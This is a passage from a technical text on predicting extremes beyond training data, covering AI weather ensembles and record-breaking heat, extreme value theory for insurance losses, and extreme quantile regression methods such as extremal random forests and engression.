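An *ensemble* produces many forecasts, often about 50, so it can show how likely an extreme is, which a single-number forecast can't. The share of forecasts above a given level serves as the probability of exceeding it. The standard penalty for such a probability is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not).

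Suppose records occur on 10% of days and nobody can predict which. One forecaster gives a probability of 10% every day and another gives 90%. On days with records, their squared-error penalties are 0.81 and 0.01, so the second forecaster looks far better. Over all days, the average penalties are 0.09 and 0.73, so the first forecaster, whose probability matches the true frequency, does far better. A fair evaluation therefore has to include the days when a record could have occurred but didn't.

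The *threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score* applies this idea to every level above a threshold u:

score = ∫ (F(z) − 1{x ≤ z})² dz, from z = u to ∞

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most z, x is the actual outcome, and 1{x ≤ z} equals 1 if x is at most z and 0 otherwise. The integral adds up the Brier penalties at each level z. Lower scores are better. In an example from Van Velthoven and colleagues, the record is 40 °C and the forecast is a normal distribution with a mean of 41 °C and a standard deviation of 1 °C. If the day reaches 43 °C, the penalty is about 1.45, because the forecast gave too little probability to such heat. If it reaches only 38 °C, the penalty is about 0.60 for the false alarm. Any other outcome below 40 °C would get the same 0.60, because differences below the threshold don't affect the score.

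The threshold has to be fixed before the outcome is known. The score is then *proper*, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the score restored the correct ranking, giving the perfect forecaster 0.018 and the extremist 0.575. But a third forecaster who ignored all the predictable information got 0.019, so the score barely separated excellent forecasts from uninformed ones. In several of their experiments, statistical tests based on an ordinary score for the whole distribution detected differences between forecasts at least as well.

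### AI ensembles beyond the record

Two studies from October 2026 apply such scores to AI ensembles, which are trained to represent a range of outcomes. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four of them, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast, WeatherNext 2 and GenCast-mini, with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble. They tested the models on 2022 and took the records from 1979 to 2021, so every value that broke a record lay beyond the local range of ERA5 values in each model's training period. They measured how far a value lay beyond the record in local standard deviations, calculated from the yearly extremes for that place and month.

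With the threshold at the old heat record, the four AI ensembles improved the threshold-weighted score by 18–34% two days ahead and 2–10% ten days ahead. With the threshold two standard deviations beyond the record, the improvements were 55–62% and 26–46%. The AI models' advantage for heat therefore grew as the threshold moved outwards, whereas it should have shrunk if they generally failed outside the local range.

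The results for the most extreme heat, more than two standard deviations above the record, rest on only 28 combinations of place and time in 2022, and some of these probably belonged to the same heatwave. The score also includes the millions of cases without such heat, so at this threshold it mostly measures how well a model avoids false alarms. The probability that the physics-based ensemble gave to such heat was about 8 times the actual frequency, while the ratio for the AI ensembles was between 0.6 and 2.5. On the 28 cases alone, three of the four AI ensembles did worse than the physics-based one.

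WeatherNext 2 shows the same pattern when the threshold is the old record, with about 99% of its improvement coming from cases in which no heat record was broken. Avoiding false alarms helps people who must act on warnings, but it is different from predicting a record when one occurs. Some of the physics-based ensemble's errors may also come from a dataset mismatch, since the thresholds came from ERA5 and the ensemble has a slightly different climate.

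Cold records give better evidence of forecasting beyond the range. In two-day forecasts of the 203 cases more than two standard deviations past the cold record, all four AI ensembles had lower penalties than the physics-based ensemble. WeatherNext 2 roughly halved the penalty, from 0.74 to 0.38 °C. The results for wind were weaker. In two-day forecasts, three of the AI ensembles improved the score at the old record by 16–19%, but GenCast-mini was 29% worse. In ten-day forecasts at two standard deviations beyond the record, only ArchesWeatherGen was still ahead.

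Wessel and colleagues studied only heat, using a finer grid and two ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast. Three days ahead, these improved the Brier score for records by 24% and 21% respectively. A simple statistical correction of the physics-based ensemble, which weather services routinely apply, improved it by 14%. The researchers also counted records that were hotter than every forecast in an ensemble, and so would have surprised anyone relying on it. Depending on lead time, these made up 39–45% of records for the physics-based ensemble, 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for GenCast. However, the study defined records using data only up to 2017, and WeatherNext 2 was trained on data through 2021, so some of these "records" may have been within the range of its training data.

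The results here also depend on which dataset is treated as the truth. ERA5 contains 622,799 record cases for 2022 on this grid and the HRES analysis 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. The figures above use the HRES analysis. Against ERA5, the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead, and the AI ensembles had the better score three and a half days ahead. In the study by Van Velthoven and colleagues, switching from ERA5 to the HRES analysis made the advantage at the old heat record negative for three of the four AI ensembles at most lead times, though it generally became positive again at longer ones.

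Wessel and colleagues used 5,778 weather stations as a partly independent check. WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for station records by 10% at three days, and GenCast improved it by 7%. About half of the station records still exceeded every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble. So the AI ensembles forecast record heat better than the physics-based one, at least in 2022, but still missed much of it.

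In November 2026, Messori and colleagues nevertheless concluded that physics-based models generally remain best for record-breaking events. Their review covers 73 peer-reviewed papers and excludes preprints, so it does not include the October results. Its evidence on records comes mostly from the study by Zhang and colleagues and from individual events. Zhang and colleagues had expected ensembles to face similar difficulties because they learn from the same historical data, and Physics World reports that the group is now testing this. The October studies are evidence against that expectation for heat, but the question remains open for wind. Neither study covers rainfall, the variable that matters most to a flood insurer.

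### Removing the strongest storms from training

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner experiment by changing only the training data of FourCastNet, an AI weather model. They removed every training sample in which air pressure at sea level fell below 988 hectopascals anywhere in the tropics. Lower pressure means a stronger storm, so this removed nearly all cyclones of Category 3 and above. For a control version, they removed the same number of samples at random from those without such storms. They then tested both versions, and a third trained on all the data, on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018–2023.

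The full and control versions forecast these storms fairly well, though they somewhat underestimated their strength. In forecasts from the version trained without strong cyclones, pressure barely fell below 980 hectopascals, whereas Category 5 begins at about 970. When given a storm already stronger than any tropical storm in its training data, this version predicted that the storm would weaken. It forecast ordinary global weather as well as the other versions did, so average scores would not have revealed the problem. All versions forecast the same 20 storms, so the selection of extreme outcomes can't explain the difference between them.

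The weakened model's training data still contained many storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hectopascals. Those storms draw their energy from a different process than tropical storms do and have a different relation between pressure and wind, so training on them did not help the model predict tropical storms with similar pressures.

Sun and colleagues also removed strong cyclones from one ocean at a time. A model trained on strong cyclones from elsewhere, but none from the western Pacific, predicted that all 13 Pacific test storms would intensify. On 3 of them, it did about as well as the model trained on all the data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) call this transfer between regions *translocation* in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*. They examine the Dubai storm of 2024, which brought twice the highest rainfall in the region's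 training data. GraphCast forecast the storm eight days ahead, which they attribute to similar storms elsewhere in the training data.

A local record can therefore be a much easier test than it looks. The first 40 °C day in the United Kingdom, in July 2022, had no precedent there, but the training data for a global model included many such days from hotter countries. The studies of records don't separate cases with a precedent elsewhere from those with none. Their good results may reflect an ability to apply patterns from other places more than an ability to extrapolate beyond the training data. This suggests adding flood losses from other regions to the insurer's 1,000 records, provided those floods have similar causes.

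There is some evidence that generative models can go a little beyond their training data. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes StormGen, a model that generates artificial rainstorms. Its developers withheld from training the 96 storm windows with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, including Hurricane Harvey. They then gave the model the initial rainfall of each withheld storm and a general instruction to produce an extreme storm. Many of the generated storms passed the boundary separating the withheld storms from the training data, towards the longest and most intense of the withheld storms. This does not show that the model generates such storms at the correct rate, which an insurer would need.

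### Materials and proteins above the training maximum

People searching for new materials, drugs and proteins want ones that outperform every known example. A chemist, for instance, has measurements of known alloys and hopes to find one stronger than any of them. Engelke and colleagues name protein fitness, a measure of how well a protein does a given job, as another quantity that learned models have trouble extrapolating.

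Developers can imitate the search by sorting the known materials by strength, training a predictor on the weaker ones and testing it on the strongest. Cheng and colleagues used this design for their tables of word problems. It is stricter than a test on local weather records, because no example anywhere in the training data has a value as high as the test values. Random forests and nearest-neighbour methods average training values, so they cannot predict above the training maximum. Other methods can do so only by extrapolating a pattern from the weaker materials.

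A test set that contains only exceptional materials creates the forecaster's dilemma, because a developer can improve the result by adding a constant to every prediction. A fair test mixes the exceptional materials with ordinary ones the model hasn't seen and counts the false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10,000 candidates exceed the training maximum. A useful model might predict that 200 do and be right about 60 of them. A model with a large added constant would identify all 100, but only by predicting that all 10,000 exceed the maximum. A laboratory that tested all of them would waste 99% of its experiments.

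Measurement error can also make a model seem to underpredict the strongest materials. Suppose measured strengths have a standard deviation of 10 units, and half of their variance is random error. The samples that measure more than 20 units above average will average 23.7 units above it, but their true strengths will average only 11.9 units above it, because samples with positive errors are more likely to pass the cutoff. Even a model that predicted true strength perfectly would therefore place these samples only about half as far above average as their measurements do. Comparing the predictions with new measurements of the selected samples removes this effect, because the new errors did not influence which samples were selected.

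### Searching for the best design

Chemists usually have a program search for the candidate with the highest predicted value, which favors overestimated candidates as well as good ones. Suppose a million candidates have true values and prediction errors that are independent and normally distributed with equal spread. Measured in standard deviations of the true values, the candidate with the highest prediction has a predicted value about 6.9 above average and a true value about 3.4 above average. That is only half the predicted distance above average, but it is still very good compared with the best candidate in the pool, which is at 4.9.

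If the errors are three times as spread out as the true values, the winner's predicted value rises to 15.4 and its true value drops to 1.5. Errors are usually largest far from the training data, and a program that can construct new candidates may produce them there.

Suppose the true strength of an alloy is 10x − x², where x is the percentage of some additive, and the measured alloys have x between 0 and 4. The highest measured strength is 24, at x = 4, but the true maximum is 25, at x = 5, just outside the data. A ReLU network that fits the data well will continue along the slope at the edge, which is 2, and predict 24 + 2(x − 4). A search allowed to go up to x = 10 will choose x = 10, where the predicted strength is 36 and the true strength is 0. A model whose predictions return to the training average outside the data would keep the search within the measured range, but it would never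 suggest the improvement at x = 5. Reward models are overoptimised for the same reason.

*Conservative training* makes the predictor pessimistic about the candidates that a search would pick. The developer runs a search against the predictor during training and adds a term to the training penalty:

penalty = average squared error + α × (average prediction for candidates found by the search − average prediction for measured candidates)

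The extra term pushes down predictions at the points the search has reached, and α sets how strongly. The squared error keeps predictions close to the measured values where there are data. The developer then repeats the search with the revised predictor, which exposes the next set of overestimates.

In the alloy example, if this training reduces the predicted slope beyond x = 4 by 1, the slope is still 1, so the search still runs to x = 10 and returns a useless alloy. If it reduces the slope by 3, the slope becomes −1 and the search stops at x = 4, where the true strength is 24. The search then avoids the useless alloy but misses the slightly better one at x = 5. The developer cannot determine the right amount of pessimism from the measured alloys alone, because it depends on the true curve outside the data. A few new experiments would help. Measurements at x = 5 and x = 6 would give 25 and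 24, and a predictor retrained on them would have evidence of the peak.

Conservative predictions are deliberately biased, so they are useful for choosing a candidate but not for estimating how good it is. The direction of the bias depends on the goal. The insurer's planner searches for the layout with the lowest predicted flood loss, so training must push predictions up for the layouts the search finds.

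## Estimating the chance of outcomes larger than any observed

Insurers sometimes have to price losses they have rarely seen. McNeil (1997), in *Estimating the Tails of Loss Severity Distributions Using Extreme Value Theory*, analysed 2,156 Danish fire losses of over a million kroner each. Only six were between 50 and 200 million, a range that a reinsurer (an insurer of insurers) might want to cover. A curve fitted to all 2,156 losses mostly reflects the smaller ones and may fit the largest badly.

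The flood insurer can calculate the chance of a new record from exchangeability alone, but not how large that record is likely to be. Extreme value theory adds an assumption about the tail, which lets the insurer estimate the probability of a flood exceeding any given level.

### Largest values and excesses

The older of two methods divides the data into blocks of equal size, often years, and keeps only the largest value in each. Let M be the largest of n independent values from one distribution. Since M tends to grow with n, the theory subtracts one constant from it and divides by another, both of which may change with n. If the rescaled maximum approaches any limiting distribution (other than a single fixed value), then for large n

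P(M ≤ x) ≈ exp{−[1 + γ(x − b)/a]^(−1/γ)}

Here b sets the location, a sets the scale, and the *shape parameter* γ sets the weight of the tail. When γ is zero, the formula becomes exp{−e^(−(x − b)/a)}, the Gumbel distribution. Fisher and Tippett identified the possible limits in 1928, and Gnedenko completed the proof in 1943. McNeil compares the theorem's importance to that of the central limit theorem, which explains why sums of many independent values tend to follow a bell curve.

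Coles (2001), in *An Introduction to Statistical Modeling of Extreme Values*, explains why maxima have so few possible limiting distributions. The largest of 10,000 values is also the largest of ten maxima, each taken over 1,000 values. If maxima over 1,000 values have the limiting shape, the largest of ten such maxima must have the same shape, with a new location and scale. Only the distributions in the formula keep their shape in this way.

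The other method uses every value above a high threshold u and studies the excess, the amount by which the value exceeds u. For a high enough threshold,

P(X − u > y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + γy/σ)^(−1/γ)

This is the generalized Pareto distribution, with scale σ. When γ is zero, it becomes the exponential e^(−y/σ). The original theorem comes from Balkema and de Haan (1974), in *Residual Life Time at Great Age*, and Pickands (1975), in *Statistical Inference Using Extreme Order Statistics*. Pickands notes that the required condition holds for all common continuous distributions. The same γ appears in both limits in the modern statement by Engelke and colleagues.

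The "life time" in the title comes from an earlier paper. De Haan (1971), in *Weak Limits of Residual Life Times*, considers a light bulb that has already burned for t hours and asks how much longer it will last. The same mathematics applies to a storm that has already passed some level. Let S(x) be the limiting chance that the rescaled excess is greater than x. Raising the threshold again must give the same shape on a new scale, and de Haan shows that this requires

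S(x + y + cxy) = S(x) · S(y)

for some constant c. If c is zero, only exponential tails satisfy the equation. If c is positive, only power laws of the form (1 + cx)^(−α) do, which is the generalized Pareto formula with α = 1/γ. A negative c is impossible for a distribution with no finite maximum.

Keeping only the largest value per block wastes data, because a year with three enormous floods contributes one value, just as a quiet year does. Sometimes only these maxima are available. *A horse racing between the block maxima method and the peak-over-threshold approach* (Bücher and Zhou, 2018) gives the example of river records that contain only each year's highest level. The insurer has every loss, so it can use the excesses over a threshold.

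### Three types of tail

The sign of γ determines the type of tail. The examples are McNeil's.

| γ | Limiting tail | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | Power law with exponent 1/γ | Pareto, Cauchy, Student's t |
| Zero | Exponential | Normal, exponential, gamma, lognormal |
| Negative | Finite maximum at u − σ/γ | Uniform, beta |

The power law in the table of record sizes, where each doubling of the loss divided its probability by four, has γ = 0.5. With a threshold of 20 million, a scale of 8 million and γ = −0.1, no loss could exceed 100 million.

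The lognormal distribution has a heavy tail in the usual sense, but its γ is zero. McNeil avoids this conflict by calling a tail heavy only if γ is positive.

Belzile and Davison (2026) point out in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* that the tail of normally distributed data approaches its limiting shape, γ = 0, so slowly that the fitted γ is negative in practice. An estimate of γ therefore describes the tail near the threshold, and the tail may have a different shape further out.

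### From 50 losses to an extreme quantile

The insurer first chooses a threshold of u = 20 million, which k = 50 of its n = 1,000 losses exceed. It then fits the generalized Pareto distribution to the 50 excesses, usually by maximum likelihood, which means finding the σ and γ that make the observed excesses most probable. Suppose this gives σ = 8 million and γ = 0.3. Multiplying the share of losses above the threshold by the fitted tail gives

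P(X > x) ≈ (k/n) · [1 + γ(x − u)/σ]^(−1/γ)

To find an *extreme quantile*, a level exceeded so rarely that the sample has few or no values above it, the insurer sets this probability to p and solves for x:

x = u + (σ/γ) · [(k/(np))^γ − 1]

For a level exceeded once in 10,000 losses, p is 0.0001 and k/(np) is 500. Since 500^0.3 is about 6.45, the level is 20 + 26.7 × 5.45, or about 165 million. When γ is zero, the formula becomes u + σ ln(k/(np)), which gives 70 million. In the next table, the threshold and scale stay fixed and only γ changes.

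| γ | Level exceeded once in 10,000 losses | Chance that a loss exceeds 200 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 70 million | 1 in 120 billion |
| 0.3 | 165 million | 1 in 18,000 |
| 0.5 | 362 million | 1 in 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,012 million | 1 in 470 |

The estimated level depends heavily on γ, and 50 losses are too few to estimate γ precisely. Belzile and Davison give the large-sample variance of the maximum likelihood estimate, which implies a standard error of (1 + γ)/√k, or 0.18 here. A 95% confidence interval for γ runs from about −0.06 to 0.66. With σ fixed at 8 million, the ends of this interval correspond to levels of about 61 and 740 million. Refitting σ at each end raises σ for the low γ and lowers it for the high one, which narrows the range to roughly 90 to 600 million. To narrow the confidence interval for γ to ±0.05, the insurer would need about 2,600 losses above the threshold,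 or 52,000 losses in all if 5% exceed it.

Estimates of γ from real data can also be too imprecise to identify the type of tail. Coles estimated γ at 0.288 from 37 unusually large daily changes in the Dow Jones share index, with a standard error of 0.258. That estimate is compatible with a finite maximum, an exponential tail or a very heavy tail.

The method used to calculate the interval also matters. From 48 years of daily rainfall data, Coles estimated that the level exceeded once in 100 years was 106 millimetres. The usual symmetric interval ran from 66 to 147, but rainfall had exceeded the lower end six times in those 48 years. A *profile likelihood* interval, which includes every level consistent with a tail that fits the data almost as well as the best one, ran from 82 to 186. Its upper end is much higher because the data rule out low levels far more easily than high ones.

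### How many losses to use

A lower threshold gives the insurer more data, but the additional losses are less extreme and may not follow the limiting shape. With k = 200, the standard error of γ falls to 0.09, but floods that have little in common with the largest may bias the estimate. With k = 20, the standard error rises to 0.29. For the limit theorem to apply as the sample grows, k has to increase while the fraction k/n shrinks.

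Several plots help with the choice. If the generalized Pareto distribution holds above u, it also holds above any higher threshold v, with the same γ and a scale of σ + γ(v − u). The average excess over v is then

[σ + γ(v − u)] / (1 − γ)

when γ is below 1, so a *mean excess plot* of this average against the threshold should be a straight line. In the flood example, the average excess is 11.4 million over a threshold of 20 million and 20 million over a threshold of 40 million. The line slopes upwards if γ is positive, is flat if γ is zero, and slopes downwards if γ is negative.

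Such plots can be hard to read. In Coles's rainfall data, the plot curved below a threshold of about 30 millimetres, was roughly straight from there to 60, and then dropped sharply. Only six days exceeded 60, so the drop was weak evidence, and Coles set the threshold at 30, which 152 days exceeded. A *parameter stability plot* shows the estimates of γ for many thresholds, and the analyst looks for the lowest threshold above which they stay roughly constant. Belzile and Davison warn that neighbouring estimates share most of their data, so they can look stable even when the model fits badly. A *quantile plot* checks the fit by comparing each large loss with the size that the fitted distribution predicts for its rank.

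The *Hill estimator* is a popular shortcut for tails with positive γ. It averages the logarithms of the k largest values after dividing each by the threshold:

H = (1/k) · [ln(X₁/u) + ln(X₂/u) + … + ln(Xₖ/u)]

If three losses of 40, 60 and 80 million exceed a threshold of 20 million, the Hill estimate H is the average of ln 2, ln 3 and ln 4, or 1.06. For an exact power law above the threshold, these logarithms follow an exponential distribution with mean γ, which H estimates. Weissman's formula then estimates the value exceeded with probability p as u · (k/(np))^H, where k of the n observations exceed the threshold u. A *Hill plot* shows H for each k so that analysts can look for a range where it is stable, but the line is often very jagged.

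The Hill estimator has a standard error of γ/√k, less than a quarter of the maximum likelihood estimator's when γ is 0.3. It is more precise because it assumes an exact power law, which requires σ = γu. In the flood example, γu is 6 million and σ is 8 million. If the fitted distribution were correct, the Hill estimator would average about 0.37 on 50 such losses, rather than the true 0.3, and Weissman's formula would then give a level of about 200 million instead of 165 million. The error of 0.07 in γ is larger than the estimator's standard error, so an insurer relying on that standard error would be confident in the wrong value. Adding the same amount to every loss also changes the Hill estimate, even though the shape of the tail stays the same.

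Belzile and Davison reviewed more than 40 ways to choose the threshold and applied most of them to summer rainfall in Padova from 1878 to 2016. In the methods based mainly on maximum likelihood, γ ranged from 0.07 to 0.24, but the level exceeded once in 100 years stayed between 108 and 125 millimetres. In those based on the Hill estimator or similar ones, the 100-year level ranged from 48 to 348 millimetres. The narrow range offers the insurer limited reassurance, because a 100-year level lies within 139 years of data, while the insurer wants a level exceeded once in 10,000 losses from a file of 1,000. Belzile and Davison conclude that there is usually no correct threshold, since most distributions change gradually from their ordinary values to their tail.

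### When the fitted mean is infinite

The average excess over the threshold is the area under the generalized Pareto tail:

∫ (1 + γy/σ)^(−1/γ) dy, from y = 0 to ∞, = σ/(1 − γ)

This holds only if γ is below 1, which matches the earlier condition that a power law's exponent, here 1/γ, must exceed 1. In the flood example, the average excess rises from 16 million to 80 million as γ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and it is infinite when γ is 1 or more. The variance is infinite once γ reaches 0.5.

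Some insurance data come close to this boundary. *Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry* (Albrecher and Beirlant, 2025) describes large marine liability claims for which the estimate of γ varies between 0.8 and 1.1 depending on k, the number of claims used. The average excess is five times σ at 0.8 and infinite at 1.1, so the choice of k alone can determine whether the fitted mean is finite.

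A contract limit makes the expected payment finite for any γ, but its size remains uncertain because it still depends heavily on γ. Suppose the flood insurer buys cover for the part of each loss between 80 and 200 million. With the threshold and scale unchanged, the expected payment per flood is about 32,000 if γ is 0.3 and 407,000 if γ is 1.

### When the assumptions fail

The simplest versions of the theorems assume independent values from one distribution, but floods often come in clusters because one storm can cause several. Coles shows that the maximum of a dependent series still follows a generalized extreme value distribution, with the same γ as for independent values, provided that extremes far apart in time are nearly independent. The location and scale change by an amount that depends on the *extremal index* θ, which is roughly one divided by the average number of extremes in a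 cluster.

Suppose extreme flood losses come in clusters of five, so θ is 0.2. A level that one loss in 10,000 exceeds on average then has an 18% chance of being exceeded in the next 10,000 losses, compared with 63% if the losses were independent. When it is exceeded, about five losses exceed it together. If the losses within each cluster are nearly identical, the insurer's 50 large losses also carry only about as much information as ten independent ones, and the standard error of γ rises from 0.18 to about 0.4. A common remedy is to keep only the largest loss in each cluster.

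Coles cautions that a "1000-year" level only makes sense if conditions stay the same, and prefers to describe it as a level that has a low probability of being exceeded in a given year under current conditions. If construction on the flood plain makes every flood 20% more expensive, about one loss in 5,600 exceeds the insurer's 165 million level, instead of one in 10,000. Analysts can adjust past losses for inflation, as McNeil did, or let the parameters change over time. The insurer can't learn from either method whether a past trend will continue.

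Mixed causes are harder to handle because the most dangerous one may be missing from the data. Suppose one flood in 1,000 results from a failed dam and costs 300 million. There is a 37% chance that 1,000 past losses include no such flood. If they include none, no choice of threshold would reveal the missing cause. The fitted curve could match every recorded loss perfectly and still put the chance of a loss above 200 million at 1 in 18,000, when the true chance is at least 1 in 1,000.

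A new mechanism can also make the tail thinner. Albrecher and Beirlant examine Germany's annual flood losses for 1980–2013 as a share of the value of its buildings. The smaller losses are consistent with a power law, but the 15 largest bend away from it, towards an estimated maximum of 0.28%. Insurers may also inspect the largest claims more closely, which reduces some payments. A power law with a fixed upper limit has a true limiting γ of −1, even if losses well below the limit suggest a positive γ. The theorem still holds, but the limiting shape appears only above the range the analyst used to estimate it.

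### Learning about a tail without data from it

None of the insurer's 1,000 losses exceeded 80 million, so a critic can reasonably question using them to draw conclusions about losses of 165 million. Coles grants that extrapolation takes "a leap of faith" and that there is no simple defence against this criticism. But Coles argues that engineers have to choose a height for a sea wall even if they have only ten years of measurements, and that a method with some mathematical rationale is better than one with none. Coles adds that nobody has proposed a more credible alternative.

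An insurer that uses a different curve also has to extrapolate. If it fits a lognormal distribution, it fixes γ at zero without estimating it. Treating a random forest's highest output as the largest possible loss implies that a new record has no chance of happening, which contradicts the 1 in 1,001 chance from exchangeability. Engelke and colleagues point out that any guarantee in a region without data needs some assumption. The assumption here is fairly weak, since it requires only that the tail settle into a regular shape, and the insurer can use the data to test part of it. For example, the fitted flood curve predicts two or three losses above 60 million, and the insurer can count how many there were.

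The reply is a weaker answer to someone who thinks the insurer should not give a number at all. McNeil lists declining the business as a legitimate option when experience is too limited. The limit theorems justify the form of the curve, but not the estimate of γ or the assumption that 20 million is high enough for that form to apply. Coles recommends treating the calculated uncertainty as a lower bound, because the calculation assumes the model is correct.

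Better information may have to come from outside the loss records, such as engineering studies of the dams upstream or the total value of property on the flood plain. Albrecher and Beirlant note that insurers combine their own scarce data with data on related risks and expert opinion, and sometimes have to price a risk with no past losses on record.

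## Learned predictors with explicit assumptions about the tail

A tail fitted to all 1,000 losses gives the insurer the same estimate for every flood, that one loss in 10,000 exceeds about 165 million. But the figure should be higher for a flood after a week of heavy rain than for one after a single shower. Several methods therefore combine a learned model, which can find how losses depend on inputs such as rainfall, with the generalized Pareto formula, which extends the estimate past the largest loss on record.

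### Extreme quantile regression

Ordinary quantile regression estimates a chosen percentile for each input with a lopsided penalty. For the 99th percentile, an estimate that is 1 million too low carries 99 times the penalty of one that is 1 million too high, so the best estimate is the level that 99% of similar losses stay below. The method needs a reasonable number of losses above that level, but among 1,000 losses, on average only one exceeds its 99.9th percentile. *Neural Networks for Extreme Quantile Regression* (Pasche and Engelke, 2022) shows that beyond the 99.9th percentile, estimates from samples of this size fall well below the true values, even when there are no inputs, because they can't exceed the largest observation.

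*Extreme quantile regression* uses the learned model only up to a moderately high percentile and the tail formula from there on:

1. A quantile model estimates the 80th percentile, say, for each input x. Call this u(x).
2. The insurer subtracts u(x) from every loss that exceeds it, which leaves about 200 excesses. Each u(x) should come from a model that did not train on that particular loss, because overfitting would distort the excesses.
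3. A second model learns how the tail's scale σ(x) and shape γ(x) depend on the input, by making the observed excesses as probable as possible.
4. The formula then gives the level that a loss exceeds with probability p:

u(x) + (σ(x)/γ(x)) · [(0.2/p)^γ(x) − 1]

Suppose the fitted values for two kinds of flood are as follows, in millions.

| | u(x) | σ(x) | γ(x) | Level exceeded once in 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
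| After one shower | 6 | 3 | 0.3 | 94 |
| After a week of rain | 20 | 10 | 0.3 | 313 |

Both levels are above the record of 80 million. Like the single tail fit, they depend heavily on γ, which is why much of the research in this field aims to stabilize the estimate of γ.

### Forests, boosting and neural networks

A random forest normally can't predict above the largest value in its training data, here 80 million. *Extremal Random Forests* (Gnecco, Terefe and Engelke, 2022) avoids this limit by using the forest only to decide which past floods are relevant. A past flood gets a high weight if the trees often put it in the same group as the new one. The method then fits σ and γ to the weighted excesses, with a penalty λ(γ − γ₀)² that pulls γ towards a common value γ₀ for all inputs. *Generalized random forest for extreme quantile regression* (Vidagbandji, Berred and colleagues, 2025) uses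 a similar forest with block maxima instead of excesses.

*Gradient boosting for extreme quantile regression* (Velthoen, Dombry and colleagues, 2021) uses two sequences of small trees to estimate the tail, one for its scale and one for its shape. Both sequences start from constant values fitted to all the excesses, and each new tree makes a small correction. A single very large excess could cause a huge correction, so the method caps the size of each one. It also usually uses simpler trees and a slower learning rate for the shape than for the scale. On daily rainfall at seven Dutch weather stations, the method found heavier tails in summer and autumn than in winter and spring, a pattern that a fixed shape parameter γ would have missed.

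Pasche and Engelke use a neural network with two outputs. They found that training was more stable when the network predicted σ(γ + 1) instead of σ, because errors in that quantity are less correlated with errors in γ. Also giving the network u(x) as an input improved its accuracy. They suggest restricting γ to between −0.5 and 0.7, which they say covers almost all practical cases. That range would not cover the marine liability claims, with estimates of γ between 0.8 and 1.1, and it rules out an infinite mean regardless of the data.

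The forest has the best theoretical support. Gnecco and colleagues prove that its estimates of σ and γ approach the true values as the data grow, though the proof assumes that u(x) is known, that the excesses follow the generalized Pareto distribution exactly, and that γ is positive. Velthoen and colleagues have no such proof for boosting, because the penalty it minimises is not convex and so may have several low points.

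The tail-based forest and boosting were similarly accurate. Gnecco and colleagues simulated 2,000 records with one relevant input among as many as 40, and both methods predicted the level exceeded once in 2,000 cases much better than ordinary quantile forests did. They also fitted each method to the weekly wages of about 3,250 men from the 1980 US census and tested it on about 29,000 others. The ordinary forest did well at the 90th percentile but deteriorated quickly above it. For the two tail-based methods, the share of wages above each predicted percentile was about as close to the correct share as it would have been with the true percentiles. Pasche and Engelke found that their network generally beat boosting in simulations, especially at the highest levels. The network needed the most tuning. All these comparisons were made by the methods' own developers.

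### Floods on the Aare

In the test most relevant to an insurer, Pasche and Engelke used a time-series version of their network to forecast the tail of the distribution of the next day's flow in the river Aare at Bern. The inputs were the previous ten days of flow at Bern and at an upstream station, plus rainfall at six places. They trained the network on 10,349 days from 1930 to 1958 and tested it on the following 20,697 days, up to 2014, without retraining.

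The test period includes the flood of August 2005, the largest since measurements began at Bern. On the day before the river first passed its 100-year level, the network forecast a probability of roughly 2.5% that this would happen, 920 times the everyday value of about 1 in 36,500.

Pasche and Engelke consider an example rule that issues a warning when the predicted flood probability reaches 100 times its everyday value. The river passed the 100-year level in four periods during the test, and the rule would have given a warning before each of them. It would have issued about 70 warnings in all, or 1.3 a year, so most would have been false alarms. Four events are too few to estimate how often such a rule would miss a flood. Over the whole test, flows exceeded the predicted levels slightly more often than they should have.

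Floods at Bern became larger in the 1990s for reasons the Swiss authorities could not identify. A fixed 100-year level estimated from the early data was far too low afterwards. Pasche and Engelke argue that the network adapts to such changes because they show up in its daily inputs. It would fail to adapt if the same rain and upstream flow began to produce more water at Bern.

### When the inputs are also beyond the data

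Extreme quantile regression extrapolates to outcomes beyond the training range, but an ordinary learned model still estimates the tail parameters σ(x) and γ(x). If the wettest storm in training dropped 250 millimetres of rain, a forest predicts the same tail for a 400-millimetre storm as for a 250-millimetre one. Extrapolating to inputs beyond the training range requires another assumption, and the available methods differ mainly in which one they make.

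*Engression* (Shen and Meinshausen, 2023) assumes the model Y = g(X + η), which adds random noise η to the input X before applying the curve g. The usual model, Y = g(X) + η, adds the noise afterwards. Engression's assumption would suit the insurer if rainfall over the whole catchment differed randomly from the gauge reading, since the loss depends on the rain that actually fell.

Suppose g(x) = x², the training inputs run from 1 to 3, and η is spread evenly between −1 and 1. At x = 2, the outcomes run from 1 to 9, the values of the curve at 1 and 3, so we can infer the range of the noise from the data. At x = 3, the outcomes run from 4 to 16, and a quarter of them exceed 12.25, the value of the curve at 3.5. We can therefore use the spread of outcomes at x = 3 to trace the curve as far as x = 4, and we could trace it further if the noise had a wider range.

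A model that learns only the average outcome discards this information. Engression trains a network to simulate the whole range of outcomes for each input. The training penalty is the average distance between a simulated outcome and the real one, minus half the average distance between two simulated outcomes. Subtracting the second term keeps the network from producing the same value every time. For a single number, this penalty is the unweighted form of the score used for weather ensembles.

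The method needs g to keep rising or keep falling, because otherwise a high outcome could come from either side of a peak. The alloy whose strength peaks at 5% of an additive breaks this condition. The noise assumption also fails if the randomness arises after the flood, for instance from how generously claims adjusters value the damage. Outcomes at x = 3 are then scattered around g(3) and contain no information about g(4). Shen and Meinshausen show for quadratic curves that engression falls back on a straight line when its noise assumption fails. This is expected, because under that assumption a constant spread implies a constant slope. It is worse if the spread grows for an unrelated reason, because engression could then wrongly fit a steepening curve.

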